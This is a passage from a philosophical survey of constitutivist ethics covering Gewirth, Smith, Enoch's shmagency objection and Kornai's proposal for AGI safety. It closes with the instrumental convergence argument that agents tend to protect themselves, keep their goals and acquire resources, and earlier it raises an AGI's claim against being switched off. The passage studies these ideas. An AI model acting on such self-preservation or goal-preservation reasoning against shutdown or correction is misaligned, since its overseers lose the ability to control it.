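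The proposal also assumes that the system accepts the first line of Gewirth's argument, that it acts voluntarily for purposes of its own. This requires some notion of a later time, intentions stable enough to last until then, and a single "I" that has them. Kornai notes that a loose coalition of AGIs might deny that there is such an "I", and that a superintelligent system might reject the common-sense ideas of action and purpose on which Gewirth relies. A system that saw itself only as carrying out its operator's purposes might never start the argument.

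An AGI must also regard human beings as agents. Kornai points out that people have often denied the rights of their enemies by declaring them subhuman, and an AGI could do something similar to us. The computer proof doesn't help here, because its premise of essential agency already assumes that every agent counts as one from everybody's perspective. Beyleveld more usefully argues that Agnes should treat anything that behaves like an agent as one, because she violates the principle if she treats a real agent as a mere thing but not if she treats a mere thing as an agent. An AGI that had already accepted the principle would have the same reason to treat us as agents, at least where this deprived no other agent of anything important.

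Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023) develop Kornai's proposal further in *Safety without alignment*. They argue that a system's alignment with human values may fade as it evolves, while its rationality can only increase, because more rational systems will have an evolutionary advantage. They propose combining learned components such as language models with theorem provers, and experimenting in a sandbox where the system can only prove theorems. They leave open whether the reasoning part should control the part that pursues goals, and say that much of the work is still a research plan. Competition would presumably favour skill at achieving goals, but it isn't obvious that it would also favour a willingness to give up a goal because of a proof.

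Kornai and colleagues accept that the principle would also protect AGIs. They consider it unethical to design AGIs as slaves, but they think people may monitor an AGI's thoughts, much as parents use a baby monitor, until it can argue for its own right to privacy. On Gewirth's principle, an AGI that counted as an agent would have a claim against being switched off. This claim would not be absolute, because on Beyleveld's account an agent may not exercise her rights where doing so would deprive others of more important conditions of their agency. People could still shut down a system that threatened their lives, but convenience would not be a good enough reason.

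## Michael Smith's route from the ideal agent to helping and not interfering

Gewirth's argument is weakest where an agent has to turn her need for freedom and well-being into a claim on other people. Michael Smith, a philosopher at Princeton, aims at similar conclusions without requiring her to make any claim. He argues that a perfect agent would want every agent to be able to act and would not want to interfere with anyone. Ordinary agents then have reason to do what their perfect counterparts would want them to. Smith (2013), in *A constitutivist theory of reasons*, says the approach promises "the holy grail of moral philosophy", an argument that each of us would choose to act morally if we responded rationally to our circumstances.

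### Two earlier attempts

In his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*, Smith argued that people who knew all the relevant facts and made their desires coherent would end up wanting the same things. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) concludes that this argument failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who consider and reject each other's arguments and arrive at coherent but conflicting views. Shinger becomes a utilitarian, while Shcanlon bases morality on a kind of contract. Smith could show that one of them started from bad premises only if he already knew which desires are right, but he had meant to work that out from what ideal reasoners would agree on.

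His next attempt, in papers from 2011 to 2015, began with a conflict inside one mind. Davis (2016) sets it out in *Which Moral Requirements Does Constitutivism Support?*. Suppose a man wants, for its own sake, to believe that his novel is brilliant. If he is fully able to realise his desires, he will believe it even when the evidence is against it, and then he isn't fully able to know the world. Smith solved this by giving the perfect agent a further and stronger desire not to interfere with his own beliefs. He called such desires "coherence-inducing". The same conflict could arise later, so the agent should also want to protect his future beliefs and maintain his capacities.

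Smith then extended these desires to everyone. An agent relies on other people much as he relies on himself, so Smith thought it would be arbitrary for the agent's concern to stop at himself. This step supplied nearly all the moral content, but it had the least support. An egoist who protects his own future mind and ignores a stranger's can say that only one of them is his, which may be selfish but is not incoherent.

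### Capacities that don't depend on luck

The current version relies less on arbitrariness and more on security. Smith (2025), in *The Ethics of Agency*, starts from a thin conception of agency, on which an agent is anything with the capacities to know what the world is like and to realise its desires in it. An ideal agent has and uses both capacities maximally and robustly:

- **Maximally:** she could know the world whatever it was like, as far as it is knowable. She could also realise her intrinsic desires (her desires for things for their own sake) whatever they were, as far as they are realisable.
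- **Robustly:** her success isn't a fluke. If things had been slightly different, she would still have done nearly as well.

Smith takes from Williams the idea that your reasons depend on what you would want if you corrected your mistakes. In his version, you have reason to do what your ideal counterpart would want you to do in your circumstances. The counterpart is an adviser rather than a model to copy. She might eat an apple instead of a chocolate because it will bring her more pleasure in the long run. But if you could resist the chocolate only by pinching yourself very hard, she might want you to eat it.

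On Williams's view, the counterpart's intrinsic desires could be for anything. Smith argues that robustness rules this out:

1. Agents exist over time, so an ideal agent has and uses her capacities at every moment of her existence.
2. What she knows and achieves on Friday depends on Thursday, when she could have deceived herself, wrecked her own plans or let her abilities decline.
3. If she refrained only because she happened not to want to do these things, her success on Friday was fragile.
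4. So some feature that she has as an ideal agent must explain why she refrained. Smith proposes two intrinsic desires, to have these capacities and not to interfere with her use of them. She also needs self-control, in case she becomes apathetic or weak-willed.
5. Other people could also deceive her, thwart her or leave her helpless. If they refrained only because they happened not to want to, her success was again fragile.
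6. So she must live among other ideal agents. They all want every agent to have these capacities, and they all want not to interfere with anyone's use of them.

It follows that nobody could be an ideal agent alone, however clever and capable she was. Smith accepts this in *The Modal Conception of Ideal Rational Agents*, where he describes ideal agents as "social not solitary" and concludes that they are also ethically ideal.

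### Three reasons for everyone

From the desires of ideal agents, Smith derives three reasons that apply to everybody:

- to help make sure that everyone has agential capacities to exercise;
- not to interfere with anyone's exercise of them;
- beyond that, to do whatever one wants.

Smith calls the reasons to help and not to interfere moral reasons, because people have them whatever they want. So unlike Street, he can say that Caligula is making a mistake. Caligula lacks desires that every ideal agent has, and he has reason to leave his victims alone even if doing so serves nothing he cares about. Other people may also stop him, because the reason not to interfere applies only to conduct that isn't itself interference.

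The reasons to help and not interfere protect every agent, including infants, people with serious cognitive impairments and many other animals. Smith counts kangaroos, magpies and great white sharks as agents, and perhaps some insects. Only beings who can think of themselves as having the option to help or interfere have duties to help and not interfere, so a shark does nothing wrong when it eats a seal.

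Smith's theory protects many more creatures than Kant's, but it protects them only as agents. It wouldn't protect a creature that could suffer but couldn't act at all. Extreme pain counts as interference because it can overwhelm someone's ability to act, but the faintest pain may not interfere with anything. Smith could add that most creatures want to avoid pain, so hurting them also frustrates a desire. Even then, the pain matters only because of what it stops the creature from doing or getting, which seems to leave out much of what is wrong with causing it.

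Smith thinks there is no exact point between agony and the faintest pain at which interference begins. The weights of the three reasons are vague too. When the reasons conflict, the best option is the one whose mix of helping, not interfering and living as one chooses is closest to the mix in a world where everyone is ideal. It is hard to see how anyone could use this standard to decide a difficult case.

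Davis describes a conflict in which helping someone requires interfering with him. In his example, the person is told that learning econometrics would improve his capacity to know the world, but he has a very strong desire not to spend any summers studying it. Friends who enrolled him without his consent would override one of his capacities in order to develop the other. Davis argues for a presumption against interfering, partly because people build further plans and desires around a decision, even a mistaken one, so overriding it disrupts more and more of their lives. The presumption is weaker for an isolated choice, such as taking a drug that would thwart most of the person's other plans.

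Smith suggests two ways to make the weights more definite. People can look for the interpretation of the three reasons that best fits values such as freedom, equality and dignity. They can then settle any remaining cases by adopting social rules. He applies this to the trolley problem, a family of cases in which someone can save five people only if one other person dies. Most people approve of saving the five in some of these cases but not in others, which suggests that they recognise both moral reasons. But the hardest variations may have no correct answer until a society adopts a rule for them. Personal commitments can also settle cases within a small group of people who know one another's commitments, but not among strangers.

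Convention can reasonably settle some questions, such as which side of the road to drive on. But the more we leave to convention, the less of morality comes from the nature of agency. Two societies could both respect the three reasons and still disagree about how much the rich must give to the poor.

Smith's theory accounts for friendship, art and the enjoyment of nature only through the third reason. He regards this as an advantage over utilitarianism, which seems to allow people to paint or see their friends only when this produces the most good overall. On his theory, a painter's own desires can outweigh her moral reasons to stop painting and help someone. It might even be "non-morally wrong" for her to stop. But her reason to paint depends on her wanting to paint. Someone who wanted neither friends nor art would have no such reason to seek them. Smith accepts that such desires are arbitrary,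 and he thinks this arbitrariness makes it possible for people to choose how to live.

Because Smith weighs all three reasons against one another, he can count an act as morally wrong only if the moral reasons against it outweigh everything in its favour. Joshua Gert (2024) objects to this in *Moral Reasons and the Moral Problem*. He thinks that it is never irrational to do what morality requires, but that it isn't always irrational to do something else. On Gert's view, a woman who breaks a promise for the sake of her career could be acting wrongly but not irrationally. Smith has to say either that she had most reason to keep the promise or that she did nothing wrong in breaking it.

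### Would an ideal agent need these desires?

In *A Critique of Smith's Constitutivism*, Bukoski (2016) questions whether an ideal agent has to be robust in this way. Smith assumes that she has whatever it takes to remain ideal, as far as this is under her control. But a good missile destroys itself in hitting its target. Bukoski suspects that Smith favours self-preserving agents because this makes it easier to derive morality.

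Lindeman, in *Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources*, replies that even a missile's guidance system has to last until its work is finished, and that an agent's work is never finished. She borrows Kieran Setiya's distinction between activities with an end point, such as telling a joke, and activities without one, such as spending time with friends. People's intrinsic desires are typically of the second sort. A man who wants to look after his family never finishes doing so. So an agent's capacities should keep working as long as she exists.

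This is a good answer for human beings, but Smith's theory is supposed to cover agents with any intrinsic desires. The parcel carrier that raised a problem for Katsafanas would have no use for its capacities after the delivery. Lindeman could reply that it might later acquire new desires and should be ready to realise those too, but nothing it wants now gives it a reason to be ready.

Even if an ideal agent needs to preserve her capacities, she might value them only as a means. A woman who wants to finish a novel next year has reason to stay alive and clear-headed until then, without wanting these things for their own sake. Smith would reply that whether she protects her capacities depends on her interest in the novel. If she lost interest, she might let them decline.

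But she could also lose an intrinsic desire. Smith makes this point against followers of Hume who stipulate that an ideal agent's desires at different times happen to harmonise. His own theory is supposed to do better because it appeals to self-control. If an agent lost the desire not to interfere with her later self, she would still have reason not to interfere, and she could recognise this and make herself comply. A Humean can't say the same, because on the Humean view there is nothing wrong with lacking an intrinsic desire.

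This shows that agents would be more secure if they regarded the lack of such a desire as a fault, but not that it is a fault. Smith treats robustness as a test for theories of reasons. If two theories are equally economical, we should prefer the one on which ideal agents would more robustly do what they have most reason to do. If this were the only test, the best theory would be one on which people have reason to do only what they are going to do anyway, since nobody could fail to do what they have reason to do. Smith can reject that theory because it leaves no room for criticism, and he also requires a credible account of when people are open to criticism. But the Humean can then appeal to credibility too, and deny that someone who doesn't care about strangers has made any mistake in reasoning.

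### From my later self to strangers

Smith considers three other ways an agent could be safe from other people. Their desires might fit with hers, she might be powerful enough to dominate them, or they might be out of reach. He argues that all three are fragile, because allies can change their minds and rulers can lose their power. Ideal neighbours would want not to interfere, and would use self-control to avoid interfering if they stopped wanting this.

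Self-control can fail, though, and goodwill may not always be the safest arrangement. A ruler vastly stronger than everyone else might be more secure than someone who relies on her neighbours' good character. Smith claims only to have shown that his conception of the ideal agent is better than the Humean one, and he leaves the argument that it is the best "for another day".

Even if goodwill is the safest arrangement, an agent needs other people's goodwill, and it isn't clear why she must feel it herself. Caligula could be safe behind guards who were loyal to him by nature, as worker bees are to their queen. Smith would say that Caligula isn't ideal, because he doesn't live among ideal agents who have goodwill towards everyone. But Smith required such company because an agent needs protection, which the guards already provide.

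Bukoski objects that Smith treats an agent's relationship to other people as the same, in all relevant ways, as her relationship to her future self. The obvious difference is that her future self is her. Bukoski thinks that unless Smith explains why this doesn't matter, extending his argument to other people either lacks support or assumes the impartiality he wants to prove.

Lindeman thinks Smith can do without this assumption, because agents depend on one another. An agent can damage her own future by failing to help someone she will later need. If she ignores a starving child, she may lose the surgeon who would have saved her life in thirty years. She can't know whom she will need, so only an agent who wants to help everyone, and not to hinder anyone, is ready for every possibility. Lindeman grants that the agent is overwhelmingly unlikely to need any particular stranger. But she thinks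 an ideal agent must have whatever she might have needed, however unlikely the need was.

But the child might instead grow up to poison her. If the bare possibility that the child will become a surgeon gives her reason to help, the possibility that the child will become a poisoner seems to give her just as much reason not to. Lindeman notes in passing that Smith has to explain why helping people who may later hinder you doesn't count as undermining yourself. Weighing the probabilities would favor helping, since most people are more useful than dangerous. But then the agent has little reason to care about people who are unlikely to affect her, such as the very poor in distant countries, for whom a duty to help matters most.

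Lindeman's argument also seems to support the wrong kind of concern. Someone who insures her house wants the insurance company to stay in business, but not for its own sake. Similarly, an agent who helped strangers in case she needed them later might behave well, but she wouldn't have the intrinsic desire that Smith attributes to her.

### Why listen to the ideal agent?

Bukoski argues that even if ideal agents do have these desires, it doesn't follow that the rest of us have reason to act on them, because Smith uses "ideal" in two senses. In the recent papers, an ideal agent is an excellent specimen of her kind, with her capacities in perfect working order. But Smith's case for taking advice from an ideal counterpart comes from his earlier work, where the counterpart is someone well placed to judge what is desirable. The desires of an agent who is ideal in the first sense might therefore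 not be good advice.

Lindeman tries to connect the two. We want an adviser whose judgments are correct for reasons other than luck, so she has to be well informed. She also needs a desire not to interfere with her own thinking. Without it, she might deceive herself whenever this would satisfy some other desire, and if her judgments were still correct, that would be luck. So a good adviser will have whatever desires an excellent agent must have to keep her judgment sound. This argument is convincing for desires that protect the adviser's own mind, but it gives much less support to a concern for strangers, because a person can judge soundly without wanting to help them.

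Smith's comparison of agents with other kinds of thing also raises doubts. He says that "agent" is like "parasite" in that anyone who understands the word knows what makes something a better or worse one. A good parasite, for example, feeds well at its host's expense. But we don't think a burglar has reason to break into houses more skilfully just because it would make him a better burglar. Smith has to explain why being good of one's kind matters for agents when it doesn't for burglars. He answers that facts about reasons just are facts about what ideal agents would want. David Enoch asks why we should care about the function of agency, and complains that Smith replies to a substantive question with a claim about what "reason" means. Lindeman answers that Smith doesn't have to show that we must care, only that the function of agency explains reasons that everyone has.

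Advice from someone who knows more than you do raises a further puzzle. Frank Jackson (2024), in *The Moral Problem: A Correction to the Key Thought*, describes a doctor, Jane, who can give her patient one of three drugs. She is confident that drug B would partly cure him. She is also nearly certain that one of A and C would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but she can't find out which. In fact, A is the cure. A fully informed counterpart of Jane would want her to give him A, yet it would be outrageous for Jane to risk his life when B is available.

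Jackson criticizes Smith's 1994 book. Smith distinguishes what a person has reason to do given all the facts from what she has reason to do given her evidence, so he can say that Jane has reason to give A given the facts and reason to give B given her evidence. Jackson thinks this avoids the question of what she ought to do. Smith's latest version may help, because his ideal agents have plans for situations in which they know less than they do now. A sensible plan for a doctor who can't tell A from C is to give B.

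Constitutivists have long been suspected of getting morality out of agency by a trick. *The Magic of Constitutivism*, a 2015 paper by Smith, quotes Eric Wiland's comparison of them to people who claim to pull rabbits out of hats. Enoch uses the image in the title of an essay on Smith, and charges that the conclusion was there from the start. If so, Smith probably put it there when he defined robustness. An agent who succeeds only by luck does seem defective. But she could become less dependent on luck in her dealings with other people in two ways. She could get better at coping with hostile neighbours, by learning to detect their lies and defend herself, or her neighbours could stop being hostile. Smith's argument requires the second, but someone with no prior moral concern for others could reasonably ask for the first.

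## Whether being an agent can bind anyone

In *Agency, Shmagency* (2006), David Enoch argues that even if some norm follows from what it is to be an agent, this doesn't show that anyone has reason to obey it. Someone could accept the whole derivation and still ask why she should be an agent. For the sake of argument, Enoch treats Korsgaard's and Velleman's accounts of agency as "immune to criticism".

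### The shmagent

Enoch's argument relies on a comparison with games. In an illustration from Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, a chess player is sitting in a building that is about to collapse. Advancing her rook may be the correct chess move, but that doesn't tell her what to do, which is to get out. The argument can be set out as follows:

1. The rules or aim of an activity give someone reasons only if she has a reason to take part in it.
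2. The activity's own rules can't supply that reason.
3. Agency is like chess in both respects.
4. So norms that come from the nature of agency bind only those who have some independent reason to be agents.
5. Constitutivism can't explain this independent reason, so it can't fully explain why norms bind us.

Enoch illustrates the problem with a "shmagent", a being very like an agent but without whatever feature the norms come from. If someone tells the shmagent that it must aim to constitute itself to count as acting, it answers that it doesn't care about acting and is happy to perform "shmactions" instead.

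Moving to a broader conception of agency doesn't help. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, considers a constitutivist who retreats to "uberagency", a larger activity that includes both agency and shmagency. Enoch could then imagine a shm-uberagent, and so on without end. If the objection works at all, it works against every theory of this type. There might still be excellent reasons to be an agent, but they would have to come from something other than agency, which constitutivists had hoped was the source of all practical norms.

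Constitutivists can answer that being an agent binds us because nobody has a choice about it. Enoch (2011), in *Shmagency revisited*, grants for the sake of argument that we have no choice, but denies that this matters. He thinks that inferring "you should do this" from "you can't help doing this" is no better than inferring it from "you do this". His example is a man who considers patriotism unjustified but can't help being moved by the flag and the national team's results. The man can still sensibly conclude that he shouldn't care. Paakkunainen (2018), in *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism*, gives the example of someone who invents a game of stealing food from children and can no longer stop playing it. Being unable to stop doesn't seem to give her any reason to steal the food.

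These examples make it very hard to believe that inescapability alone creates authority. Most of Enoch's opponents agree that it doesn't, and they either give inescapability a different role in their arguments or don't rely on it.

### Asking for a reason is already acting

Ferrero thinks that agency differs from chess in two ways. It has the largest jurisdiction, because people exercise agency when they play chess or rob a shop, and also when they give up both and wonder what to do next. It is also closed under reflection. A chess player can stop playing to think about whether to continue, but someone who thinks about whether to go on being an agent is still exercising agency, because they are weighing reasons for action.

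Ferrero calls this dialectical inescapability, and it is compatible with people falling asleep and dying. A woman who is considering suicide isn't a shmagent, because she wants to know whether she has a good enough reason to die. If she decides that she does, she must still take the means to her end. Ferrero concludes that the shmagent undermines its own position, because it demands a reason while claiming to be indifferent to the practice of giving and asking for reasons.

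Velleman has a similar reply. As Paakkunainen reads him, asking "Why be an agent?" without a standard for answering it is like asking "How does one win?" without naming a game. If the question is about what to choose, the standards of agency must settle it, since choosing is something agents do. Paakkunainen objects that this assumes the point at issue. In chess, considerations from outside the game can bear on which move to make. For example, someone who will lose her home unless she loses the game has an excellent reason to play badly.

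Enoch replies to Ferrero that catching the sceptic in an inconsistency proves very little. A philosopher might argue, in a paper, that writing papers is intellectually corrupting. She would be inconsistent, but if her argument is sound, everyone else who writes papers has a problem. In the same way, constitutivists have to explain why the norms of agency have authority, whether or not a shmagent could ask them to.

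Ferrero replied that he only meant to show that nobody can raise the challenge from outside agency. An agent can still ask whether she should remain one, and critics can look for an inconsistency in the answer that follows from the norms of agency. This defence is fair, but it makes his result quite modest. Leffler (2019), in *New Shmagency Worries*, points out that dialectical inescapability explains why an agent can't argue her way out of agency, but something else has to explain why its norms deserve to be obeyed.

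Paakkunainen also doubts that asking the question always involves agency. A being that could think but not act might read Enoch's paper, find it convincing, and wonder whether agents have any reason to be agents. It would understand the question even though it had no use for the answer. Ferrero's argument seems to hold only for someone who is asking what to do.

### Authority without inescapability

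Silverstein thinks that constitutivists should stop talking about inescapability. He compares agency to his office, which he can leave only by doing something in it, such as standing up. That doesn't make the office inescapable, and he can still ask whether to stay. Agency is equally easy to leave, because it takes only one last action, such as swallowing a sleeping pill.

He then separates a question that an agent might ask from one that a non-agent might ask. Agents often wonder whether to suspend or end their agency, for instance by taking a nap or jumping on a grenade to save their comrades, and sometimes they should do so. Enoch suggests that a norm of agency would undermine itself if it required people to stop being agents, but Silverstein disagrees. Suppose that all action aimed at pleasure, and that pleasure was therefore the standard of correct action. People who pursue pleasure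 too consciously often get less of it, so the standard might require them to stop deliberating for a while. They would still be following the standard if they stopped, so this requirement couldn't discredit it. Hanson (2025) goes further and argues that what Hanson calls jurisdictional escapability is a hallmark of constitutive norms. Philosophers often confuse it with normative escapability.

Silverstein argues that the non-agent's question makes no sense, because only beings that can act for reasons have reasons to act. On this view, a sleeping man has no reason to wake up, because waking up isn't something he can do for a reason. Calling what shmagents do "shmaction" doesn't help, since we could just as well say that rocks perform "ractions". Silverstein also doubts that a shmagent would be much like an agent. If a feature makes action what it is, a being without it might differ from an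 agent as much as a chess-like game with no board or pieces would differ from chess.

On his view, the authority of agency's norms comes from what reasons are. A reason for action just is a consideration suitably related to action's constitutive aim. If that is right, the aim doesn't need a further norm to give it authority. According to Silverstein, Enoch himself allows that this kind of explanation might be available.

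This is probably the best position for a constitutivist, but it depends almost entirely on the claim about what reasons are. Silverstein gives good grounds for thinking that only beings who can reason have reasons, but it doesn't follow that the aim of their reasoning determines what those reasons are. Similarly, only someone who can read can consult a railway timetable, but being able to read doesn't determine when the train leaves. A realist can agree that squirrels have no reasons for action and still think that the reasons people have are independent of any aim.

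The claim also takes a different form in each theory. Velleman's version would make an agent's reasons depend on what makes sense to that agent, and Caligula's cruelty makes perfect sense to him. Anyone who is sure that Caligula has no reason to torture people will take this as evidence against Velleman's version. Constitutivists may be able to answer this objection, but they would need to defend a particular aim rather than the general strategy.

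### Doing without a reason to be an agent

Paakkunainen thinks both sides have conceded too much by debating whether the shmagent's question makes sense. It does make sense, but constitutivists don't need to answer it. Suppose there were a reason to be an agent. If it came from outside agency, constitutivism would fail as a complete theory. If it came from the nature of agency, constitutivists would have to explain how agency gives rise to it, as they already must for every other reason. Since having such a reason wouldn't help them, it is hard to see why lacking one would be a problem.

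She compares reasons with colour. A hundred objects may be red because of the way their surfaces reflect light. This explanation does not require the surface properties to be red themselves, or another red object to make the hundred red. Similarly, facts about agency might explain why certain considerations are reasons even if there is no prior reason to be an agent.

This seems right, and it removes much of the force of Enoch's original argument. But the food-stealing game is still a problem. We want to know why the standards of agency create reasons when the standards of that game don't. Paakkunainen accepts this, and says that constitutivists owed us such an explanation before Enoch wrote anything. She sketches one:

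1. Reasons for action are the considerations that good practical deliberation takes into account.
2. Good practical deliberation just is deliberation that meets the constitutive standards of agency.
3. So reasons for action are the considerations that deliberation meeting those standards takes into account.

Many philosophers who aren't constitutivists could accept the link between reasons and good deliberation. It is harder to show that good deliberation is the same as deliberating well as an agent, because the corresponding claim is often false for other roles. A good jewel thief gives a lot of weight to when the guard takes a tea break, but deliberating well as a jewel thief isn't the same as deliberating well. To show that agents are different, Paakkunainen suggests finding an account of agency that has independent support and also closely matches our most important judgments about what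 people have reason to do. Such a match would be unlikely to be a coincidence.

It is sensible to test a constitutivist theory against our existing judgments about reasons, but a theory that needs those judgments to confirm it can't do much to persuade someone who doesn't share them. Caligula would look for an account of agency that matched his own judgments. So far, the theories with the best independent support have also matched our moral judgments least well. Coherence, for example, is much easier to defend as part of agency than concern for strangers is, but someone can torture people and still be coherent.

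### If every aim gives reasons

Katsafanas can reject the assumption that a chess player needs a reason to play. Success, his principle that aims give reasons, implies that the player in the collapsing building has a reason to advance her rook, though a much weaker one than her reason to leave. On this view, inescapability explains only why a certain reason is universal, not why it is a reason, so Enoch's objection to inferring "you should" from "you can't help it" doesn't apply.

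The problem is that Success creates many other reasons. It gives the terrorist a reason to plant his bomb, and the woman with the compulsive game a reason to take the children's food. Katsafanas can say that better reasons outweigh these, but most people would deny that the woman's aim counts in favour of stealing at all. If the constitutive aim of action gets its authority from the same principle, it has authority only in the sense that her aim does, which may not satisfy someone hoping for an answer to Caligula.

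Restricting the principle to aims an agent has reason to hold would raise Enoch's question again. A constitutivist could instead restrict it to aims an agent can't give up. That excludes the ordinary terrorist, who could pursue other aims, but not the food thief or the reluctant patriot.

A better reply is that these people can disown their compulsions, whereas an agent can't disown an aim she has in everything she does. Katsafanas argues along similar lines that an agent must either approve of the aim of overcoming resistance or deplore action as such. If so, his argument depends heavily on the agent's approval, and he needs to show that nobody could feel about agency as the reluctant patriot feels about his country. A person who deplored all action would be in a bleak position, but she wouldn't obviously be contradicting herself.

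### Thin agency and thick agency

Even a successful answer to Enoch might not establish strong norms. Evan Tiffany, whose argument Leffler discusses, accepts that it is self-defeating to ask for a reason to be an agent in some minimal sense. But he thinks that this minimal agency yields only very weak norms, and that people can decline the richer kind from which constitutivists derive strong ones. In his view, constitutivists rely on the minimal conception to argue that nobody can escape agency, then on a richer one to derive their norms.

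Ferrero's defence shows how little the minimal conception contains. He describes agency as the capacity to shape one's conduct in response to the reasons one sees, and to ask for and give such reasons. Caligula and a careful egoist both have this capacity, and Ferrero says he isn't trying to derive any substantive norms from it.

Kieran Setiya has raised the related doubt that what all agents have in common is too thin a basis for substantive norms. Silverstein rightly treats this as a separate objection from Enoch's, because Setiya's could be true even if the norms of agency had complete authority and nobody switched between conceptions. But Katsafanas remarks that a constitutivist theory is less interesting the more content it starts with.

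Korsgaard's argument from unity shows how the switch could occur. In brief:

1. Nobody can avoid acting, because choosing not to act is itself an action.
2. To act, one must be committed to the Categorical Imperative.
3. So nobody can avoid being committed to the Categorical Imperative.

The claim that nobody can avoid acting is plausible if "acting" covers anything a person chooses to do. In this sense, the smoker acts when he buys another packet, and Caligula acts when he orders an execution. But the claim that acting requires a commitment to the moral law is plausible only if "acting" means something more demanding, such as moving oneself as a fully unified being. If we use the ordinary sense throughout, Korsgaard has to show that Caligula can't give an order without committing himself to the moral law, which her critics deny. If we use the demanding sense, people avoid acting all the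 time, and Caligula can ask why he should act in that sense. The maximisation problem led Katsafanas to suspect Velleman of switching between senses in a similar way.

Leffler thinks that the charge, as Tiffany makes it, begs the question. Korsgaard says that agency, at least the kind that matters for human reasons, turns out to involve a great deal when we examine it, not that there is a minimal kind and an optional richer kind. Similarly, a thirsty person can recognise water without knowing any chemistry, and we aren't equivocating if we tell her that she can't drink it without drinking hydrogen. A constitutivist can likewise identify agency by a thin description and then discover that it has a richer nature. She doesn't equivocate as long as she can show that whatever fits the thin description must also have the richer features.

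The instrumental principle may well pass this test, since it seems to come with having ends at all. Some theories with more moral content also avoid the switch. Gewirth assumes throughout only that an agent acts voluntarily for a purpose, and Smith keeps to a being that knows the world and realises its desires. But in both cases the extra content has to come from another premise. Gewirth gets it by moving from what an agent needs to what she has a right to, and Smith by requiring that an ideal agent's success should not depend on who her neighbours happen to be. So a theory can escape Tiffany's dilemma and still fail for other reasons.

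Korsgaard's best hope is her argument that anyone who chooses between their own desires needs a principle. The argument moves legitimately from a fairly thin description of agency to a slightly richer one, but the well-organised egoist is still a counterexample to the further step to the moral law.

Walden (2018), in *Nature, agency, and the nature of agency*, points out that critics can show equivocation in only one theory at a time, so even if they refute every existing theory, someone might still discover a better one. Elijah Millgram has tried to rule this out by suggesting that actions are like games, which, according to Wittgenstein, have no single feature in common. Walden is unconvinced by the evidence for this, which is mostly that every interesting definition of action so far has had exceptions. We can be fairly confident that games have no hidden nature because people invented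 them, but agency might have one that philosophers haven't yet found.

Millgram's more interesting argument compares ways of organising action with styles of computer programming. Structured programming was an achievement, and it would be absurd to claim that all programs are by nature written in COBOL, an old programming language. If people have likewise developed different ways of controlling their conduct, there may be no fixed structure of agency from which to derive norms. Walden concludes that agency, like art, is an essentially contested kind, and that this undermines traditional forms of constitutivism but leaves room for a new one.

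The comparison with programming is a weaker objection to modest theories than to ambitious ones. Programs in every language have to give a machine steps it can carry out, and all ways of organising action may likewise have to connect means with ends. It is much less likely that they all include a commitment to other people's humanity.

### Martians who deliberate

Leffler's own version of the objection uses beings who were never agents in the constitutivist's sense, so it doesn't require anyone to stop being an agent. These beings include Martians, whose belief-desire pairs pose a problem for constitutivist accounts of structural rationality. In *New Shmagency Worries*, he argues that Martians also have reasons for action that constitutivists can't explain.

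A hypothetical Martian takes some facts, such as that something would be painful, to count for or against what it might do. It weighs them, reaches a conclusion and could tell us why it acted. Nothing in its psychology involves testing maxims or willing universal laws, so on Korsgaard's theory it isn't an agent and has no reasons. Yet it seems to have reasons just as we do. Leffler adds that a theory which explains our reasons but not the Martian's has probably misunderstood ours, because both seem to be the same kind of thing.

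One reply is that human beings couldn't become Martians. Leffler is willing to grant this, since he only needs Martians to be possible. Another reply is that Martians have reasons of a different kind, just as, according to Korsgaard, other animals have their own principles in their instincts. Leffler answers that he can make his Martians so sophisticated that it is no longer plausible to treat them as we treat squirrels.

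But this freedom to stipulate is also a weakness. Korsgaard claims that nobody can deliberate and choose without being committed to the Categorical Imperative. If Leffler grants her theory for the sake of argument, he can't add that Martians deliberate without any such commitment. Silverstein makes the same complaint about Enoch's shmagents. The Martians are also agents on Ferrero's description, because they respond to reasons and can give them, so they look more like counterexamples to Korsgaard's account of agency than to constitutivism in general.

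That is still a problem for her. Many philosophers think that beliefs and desires are all that moves human beings, and an artificial agent might work in a similar way, so it would be rash to call Martians impossible. If they are possible and count as agents, a constitutivist has to work with whatever they and we have in common, which leads back to the thin side of Tiffany's dilemma.

### Why the best adviser?

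Smith's theory avoids the Martian problem because it derives a person's reasons from what an ideal agent would want, whether or not that person is ideal. Even a Martian's reasons could depend on what an idealised agent would want for it. Leffler calls theories like this partial constitutivism. These theories start from the claim that a certain kind of agency is good or justified, rather than that everyone already has it, and use that agency to explain other norms.

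Leffler objects that the value of ideal agency doesn't settle how we should respond to it. We might try to get as close to perfection as possible, or be content with something good enough. A perfectly sharp knife is a better knife, but nobody needs one to cut bread. Someone could likewise ask why she should listen to her ideal counterpart rather than a "shmideal" one that functions slightly less well.

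In one of Leffler's examples, a counterpart prefers lasagne to macaroni cheese, macaroni cheese to carbonara, and carbonara to lasagne. These preferences are circular, so the counterpart isn't ideal. But it prefers spaghetti Bolognese to all three, so it will always advise cooking that, and the incoherence makes no difference. The example isn't very persuasive, because the advice would be useless if there were no mince in the house, while an adviser with coherent preferences could still help.

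The worry about settling for a good-enough adviser is harder to answer. Smith says we find out what we have reason to do by deliberating, and our reasons match what we would be motivated to do if we deliberated well. Leffler replies that deliberating well enough might be enough. This matters a great deal for morality because a counterpart could be well informed, clear-headed and reliable in nearly all circumstances, and still be indifferent to strangers. Smith's ideal agent cares about strangers only because her capacities must be secure against every possible interference, so her concern for them depends on requiring perfection rather than competence.

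## Goals that almost any AI agent would pursue or be selected for

Smith needs a long argument about luck to show why his ideal agents want to keep their capacities as ends in themselves. AI researchers have a much shorter argument that nearly any capable agent would try to keep its capacities because they are useful. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves, preserve their goals and acquire resources unless someone explicitly counteracted these tendencies.

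In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) turned this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain goals because these would help them achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. *Instrumental Convergence* (If Anyone Builds It), a page on the website of a book about AI risk, compares such goals to petrol, which almost all drivers sometimes need to stop for, wherever they are going.

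### From any goal to the same means

The parcel carrier is the agent without drives that only wants a parcel to reach an address. If someone switches the carrier off before it delivers the parcel, the parcel probably won't arrive, so the carrier has a reason to stay switched on. The same is true if someone changes its goal to collecting stamps, so it has a reason to keep its goal. It also needs electricity, so it has a reason to get some. An agent that wanted to calculate the digits of pi would have similar reasons, and since there are always more digits, it might never have enough resources.

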